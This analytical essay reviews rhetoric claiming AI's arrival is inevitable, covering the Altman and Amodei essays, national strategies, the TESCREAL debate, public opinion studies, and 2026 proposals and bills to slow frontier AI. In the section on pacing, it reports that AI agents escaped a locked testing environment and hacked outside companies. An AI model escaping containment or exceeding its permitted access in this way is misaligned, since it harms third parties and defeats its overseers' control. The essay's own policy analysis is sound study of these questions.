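Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the following month. Barkett (2026) compares the two in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, having chosen them because leaders of rival companies wrote them for the same kind of audience at nearly the same time. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and full of flat declarations, while Amodei's is about ten thousand words long and hedged like a scientific paper. Barkett analyzes how each is built and, despite these differences, finds four moves in both.

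He calls the first self-exemption, in which an author distances himself from prophets and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes hearing leaders of AI companies talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation." He also avoids discussing uploaded minds and space exploration because they are associated with science fiction. He then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

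In the second move, teleological naturalization, the author presents AI's arrival as history's next stage. Altman writes that technology took people from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then to the Industrial Age, and that the path to the Intelligence Age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will." Barkett replies that a path has a destination whether or not anyone chooses to walk it, so the image hides the companies and investors who decided to build these systems. Altman's summary of decades of research, "deep learning worked," hides them too. Amodei gives a political version, writing that simple moral intuitions lead toward democracy and the rule of law, that humanity was already headed there, and that AI can help it arrive sooner.

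Barkett calls the third move "qualified acknowledgment", in which a writer concedes a risk without changing the forecast. Altman says that AI "will not be an entirely positive story," but in the same sentence calls the benefits so tremendous that we owe it to the future to work out the risks. He tells people worried about their jobs that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

The last move, implicit indispensability, presents the company as necessary to the future without describing it as a company. Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building AI, without saying which they mean.

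Barkett argues that competing companies have good reasons to sound different, so their agreement probably reflects their shared position. Both companies build a powerful technology with a lot of money at stake and few established rules, and an imaginary of this kind justifies their authority over it. He grants that imitation and common commercial interests may explain part of the resemblance.

Two essays are a small basis for this conclusion. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI until he left to start Anthropic, so the authors' shared past could explain the resemblance just as well as their shared position does. Barkett doesn't compare them with a company in a different position, and he suggests extending the study to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. He also says close reading can't show how audiences responded, so he treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, which may or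 may not have succeeded.

Barkett considers two other readings. One is that Amodei's opening is just the hedging any careful writer does before making strong claims. Barkett's test is whether the hedges narrow the claims that follow, and he says they don't. His own summary of Amodei suggests that they do, at least somewhat. Amodei's forecast is bold, but he gives reasons for not making it bolder. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent machine, including slow experiments and scarce data, and settles on 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, though he is open to the idea of a thousand years.

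An economist might instead read the essays as signals, with talk of inevitability keeping a company's valuation high and talk of helping humanity keeping regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this reading but considers it incomplete, because writing such an essay also helps make a chief executive into someone entitled to speak for humanity. Confirming that would require evidence of who defers to these executives, for example which legislators invite them to testify and on what subjects.

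Amodei and Altman also express less certainty in these quotations than Barkett finds. Amodei qualifies his claim about democracy with the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency," and the claim concerns political values, not the arrival of AI. Elsewhere in the essay he says he sees no strong reason to think AI by itself will favor democracy. The phrase "eternal 1991," which Barkett reads as a promise of permanent victory for liberal democracy, is Amodei's name for an optimistic outcome that depends on democracies first securing a lead in AI. Altman lists "human will" among the things that pave the path, and warns that without enough chips and energy, AI will become a scarce resource that people fight wars over.

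The sociology of expectations explains why promises about the future often combine confidence and doubt. To attract support, a promised future has to seem likely but still dependent on that support. Someone who asks for more power plants, for example, is not treating the future as settled.

Neither Altman nor Amodei repeats Kurzweil's claim that the universe has a purpose. Amodei contrasts his own forecasts with "sci-fi singularity visions," while Altman is less careful to keep his distance and titled a 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity." *VET* (Morris, 2026), a scheme for sorting public statements about AI, puts that essay, Amodei's and Kurzweil's 2005 book in a single category, "AI Hype," for accounts that expect AI to be beneficial, powerful and quick to arrive. All three fit, but the category doesn't separate authors who think history has a goal from those who don't, which is the difference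 that matters most to Kurzweil's philosophical critics.

### National strategies

Governments make similar promises. In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach published a study of official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found the same story in all four. The governments place AI in a grand line of earlier achievements, describe it as inevitable and disruptive, and warn that other countries are competing for it. They say the nation's place in this future is uncertain, so they call for leadership and announce a national path.

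The countries' paths differ a good deal. American officials relied mainly on private enterprise, and Chinese officials planned to use AI in governing society. French officials promised "AI for humanity," while German officials wanted "AI made in Germany" to support the country's existing industries. Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that governments help create the futures they describe as inevitable, because they spend large sums on them and then find it hard to change course.

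All four governments presented AI as inevitable but made different plans for it, so the claim that AI must come does not settle what a country should do about it. The study is weaker evidence that governments lock themselves into the futures they announce, because strategy documents record intentions. Japan's fifth-generation project shows that a government can announce and fund one technological future and get another. The officials' references to foreign competition may also be accurate, even if they serve a rhetorical purpose.

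### The dispute over TESCREAL

In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (which Kurzweil represents), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space), rationalism (an online movement devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with the available money) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously).

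Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that people in these movements still rank human beings by intelligence and expect a utopia for those ranked highest. They also say companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for harm they do now, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice.

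Some of the historical links are solid. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Thiel's meeting with the founders of DeepMind shows that there are personal links too. But the objection to the religious genealogies, that a claim should not be judged by its origin, also applies here, and Huxley's views are poor evidence of what an engineer at OpenAI wants today.

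The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already attacked the acronym in 2023, after Gebru and Torres began using it in public. They called the theory behind it a conspiracy theory and said it leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Bell and Taillandier's history supports them about the tradition, since Haldane and Bernal were both socialists. But Haldane was also interested in selective breeding, so the tradition was not free of eugenics. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that the seven movements disagree too much to be treated as one ideology. They disagree especially sharply about AI, since some members want to build superintelligence quickly and others want to prevent anyone from building it.

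Gebru and Torres's best argument, which doesn't depend on the acronym TESCREAL, is that nobody can list the conditions under which a system meant to do anything must be safe. Engineers normally test a product against a stated purpose, as they test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for defined tasks. A developer can reply that companies do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with weapons. Those tests find some problems, but they can't show that the list of dangers was complete.

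### What audiences believe

Critics worry about inevitability claims because people who believe them may stop trying to influence what happens. Few researchers seem to have tested this prediction directly.

In an October 2025 online poll of American adults, reported by Android Central, 64 percent thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a person can, but 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a quarter of the respondents must have given both answers. The answers are compatible, since a machine could equal people without surpassing them, but they don't suggest that the public is convinced superintelligence is coming. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 49 percent of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years.

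Many Americans also want more regulation of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 percent of adults held that view in February 2026, while only 2 percent thought AI was advancing too slowly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. So the public as a whole has not responded to talk of rapid progress by giving up on regulation. But these questions don't separate people who think AI will come whatever anyone does from people who merely expect it, and the two groups might want different policies.

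Experiments can do better because researchers randomly assign the messages people receive. The FrameWorks Institute (2026), an American group that advises campaigners on how to explain social issues, asserts in a guide that people who think AI is intelligent in a human sense are more likely to "accept harm as inevitable." Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, others read none, and all then answered questions. The institute's main brief, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), reports that explaining how people choose the data, test the programs and interpret the results weakened the belief that AI doesn't need humans to function.

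That result is relevant because someone who thinks AI runs itself has little reason to ask who could stop it. The guide's claim about accepting harm goes beyond that result. In the first two experiments, the messages covered definitions of AI, bias and responsibility, and the questions covered topics including support for regulation and confidence that society can reduce bias. The researchers didn't ask those participants whether harm was inevitable. The researchers also finished all three experiments within four months of ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people had used such systems.

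Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested a fatalistic message on about 500 American adults with management experience. Each participant received two business cases, one about a hiring algorithm and one about a loan-approval algorithm, both of which treated men and women unequally. Between the cases, a third of the participants read an opinion article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, a third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace, and the rest read no article.

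The fatalistic article made participants less willing to recommend the algorithm, by 0.28 standard deviations on a rating scale, enough to move an average participant to about the 39th percentile of those who read nothing. They also thought lawsuits more likely. Hearing that a harm was unavoidable therefore made people reject the technology instead of resigning themselves to it. But a citizen who hears that superintelligence will arrive whatever she does might react quite differently, because she can't turn it down the way a manager can decline to buy an algorithm.

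Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured support for regulation directly in a preregistered survey of a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. People who read a positive message about AI's effects on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. A short message can therefore change which policies people favor, but this one did not mention inevitability.

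Researchers could easily test the political effects of inevitability claims directly. They could tell one group that human-level AI will arrive within ten years whatever governments do, and tell another that it will arrive within ten years if companies keep investing and governments allow it. They could then ask both groups about regulation and about whether their own views matter. The result isn't obvious, because people who believe that human-level AI is certain may give up on influencing it, but they may also prepare for it.

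### Can anyone choose the pace?

In 2026 some of the people best placed to call AI's progress inevitable began asking for ways to slow it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

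The signatories stated their claim conditionally, keeping Nordmann's "if," and their case for preparing anyway resembles Roache's. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that if companies and governments don't prepare early, they will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

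In September, Amodei (2026) dropped the "if" and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the OpenAI incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. He thought the 2023 proposals for a slowdown had made little sense, because researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous models from the ones that existed then. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nordmann could have made much the same complaint about acting too early on an imagined future.

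In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced development.

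Anyone who proposes limiting the speed of AI development assumes that people can slow it down, but Amodei had sometimes written as if nobody controlled it. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes in his online notes, Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, while AI advances "at a lightning pace." These phrases describe a trend and don't strictly imply that it must continue, but a reader could easily infer that it must.

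The November essay only partly fits Barkett's scheme. Amodei now openly discusses Anthropic as a business that competes for staff and has given up revenue. He also says his strategy works better if Anthropic is the leading company, so its indispensability is no longer implicit. Although he treats the speed of AI as a choice, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a claim of convergence based on rivalry, so it could stop holding if the rivals changed their behavior.

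The rivalry is a serious obstacle. Axios compared the laboratories' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the value of each outcome to one company.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 3 | 1 |
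| The company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a company one point more whatever the other does, so both companies race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Suppose a government imposes a two-point fine on any company it catches racing. If it always catches offenders, racing is worth 2 or 0, and both companies do better by holding back. If it catches them less than half the time, the expected fine falls below one point and racing is again the better choice. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies because a limit that nobody can check won't hold.

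A forecast of disaster can also change the payoffs, making restraint easier if both sides believe it. If a company came to believe that racing alone would probably end in a disaster that hurt it as well, its payoff for doing so might fall from 4 to 2. It would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same, and the problem would become one of trust.

National laws don't reach foreign rivals, and treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program despite it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it, though it collapsed in 2019. States can restrain themselves in an arms race, but it is easier to inspect a missile site than to check what a company is training on its computers.

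Restraint may be easier after a technology arrives. Morris points out that self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their promoters predicted, even though they were available and had a better safety record than human drivers. Public distrust and regulation held them back. A country could similarly limit where people use AI, but this wouldn't prevent a laboratory from developing a dangerous model.

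Amodei's proposals drew both support and suspicion. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to the independent evaluators he had called for in September. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly." Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that arguing for regulation got Anthropic accused of "regulatory capture," or trying to get rules written in its own favor. That suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford audits that would ruin a small one. But rules can serve a company's interests and also reduce a danger, so it is better to judge a bill by whom it would bind and whether Anthropic could fail its tests.

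By early December, Congress had three serious AI bills to consider, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, which comes closest to what Amodei asked for.

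Their prospects depend on politics. Democrats will take control of both houses in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to push for legislation, although Trump has dismissed calls for it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

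Yet the administration has already intervened. Axios reports that Anthropic's disclosures in April about its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit hidden security flaws, pushed the White House into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. So a government that was reluctant to regulate has still found ways to decide when a model is released. That counts against the strongest inevitability claim, that people can't influence the process at all, but it doesn't show that they can slow the underlying research. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones overtake them, Dafoe's account of competition will look right, but if China adopts similar limits, the race will have depended on choices that governments could change.
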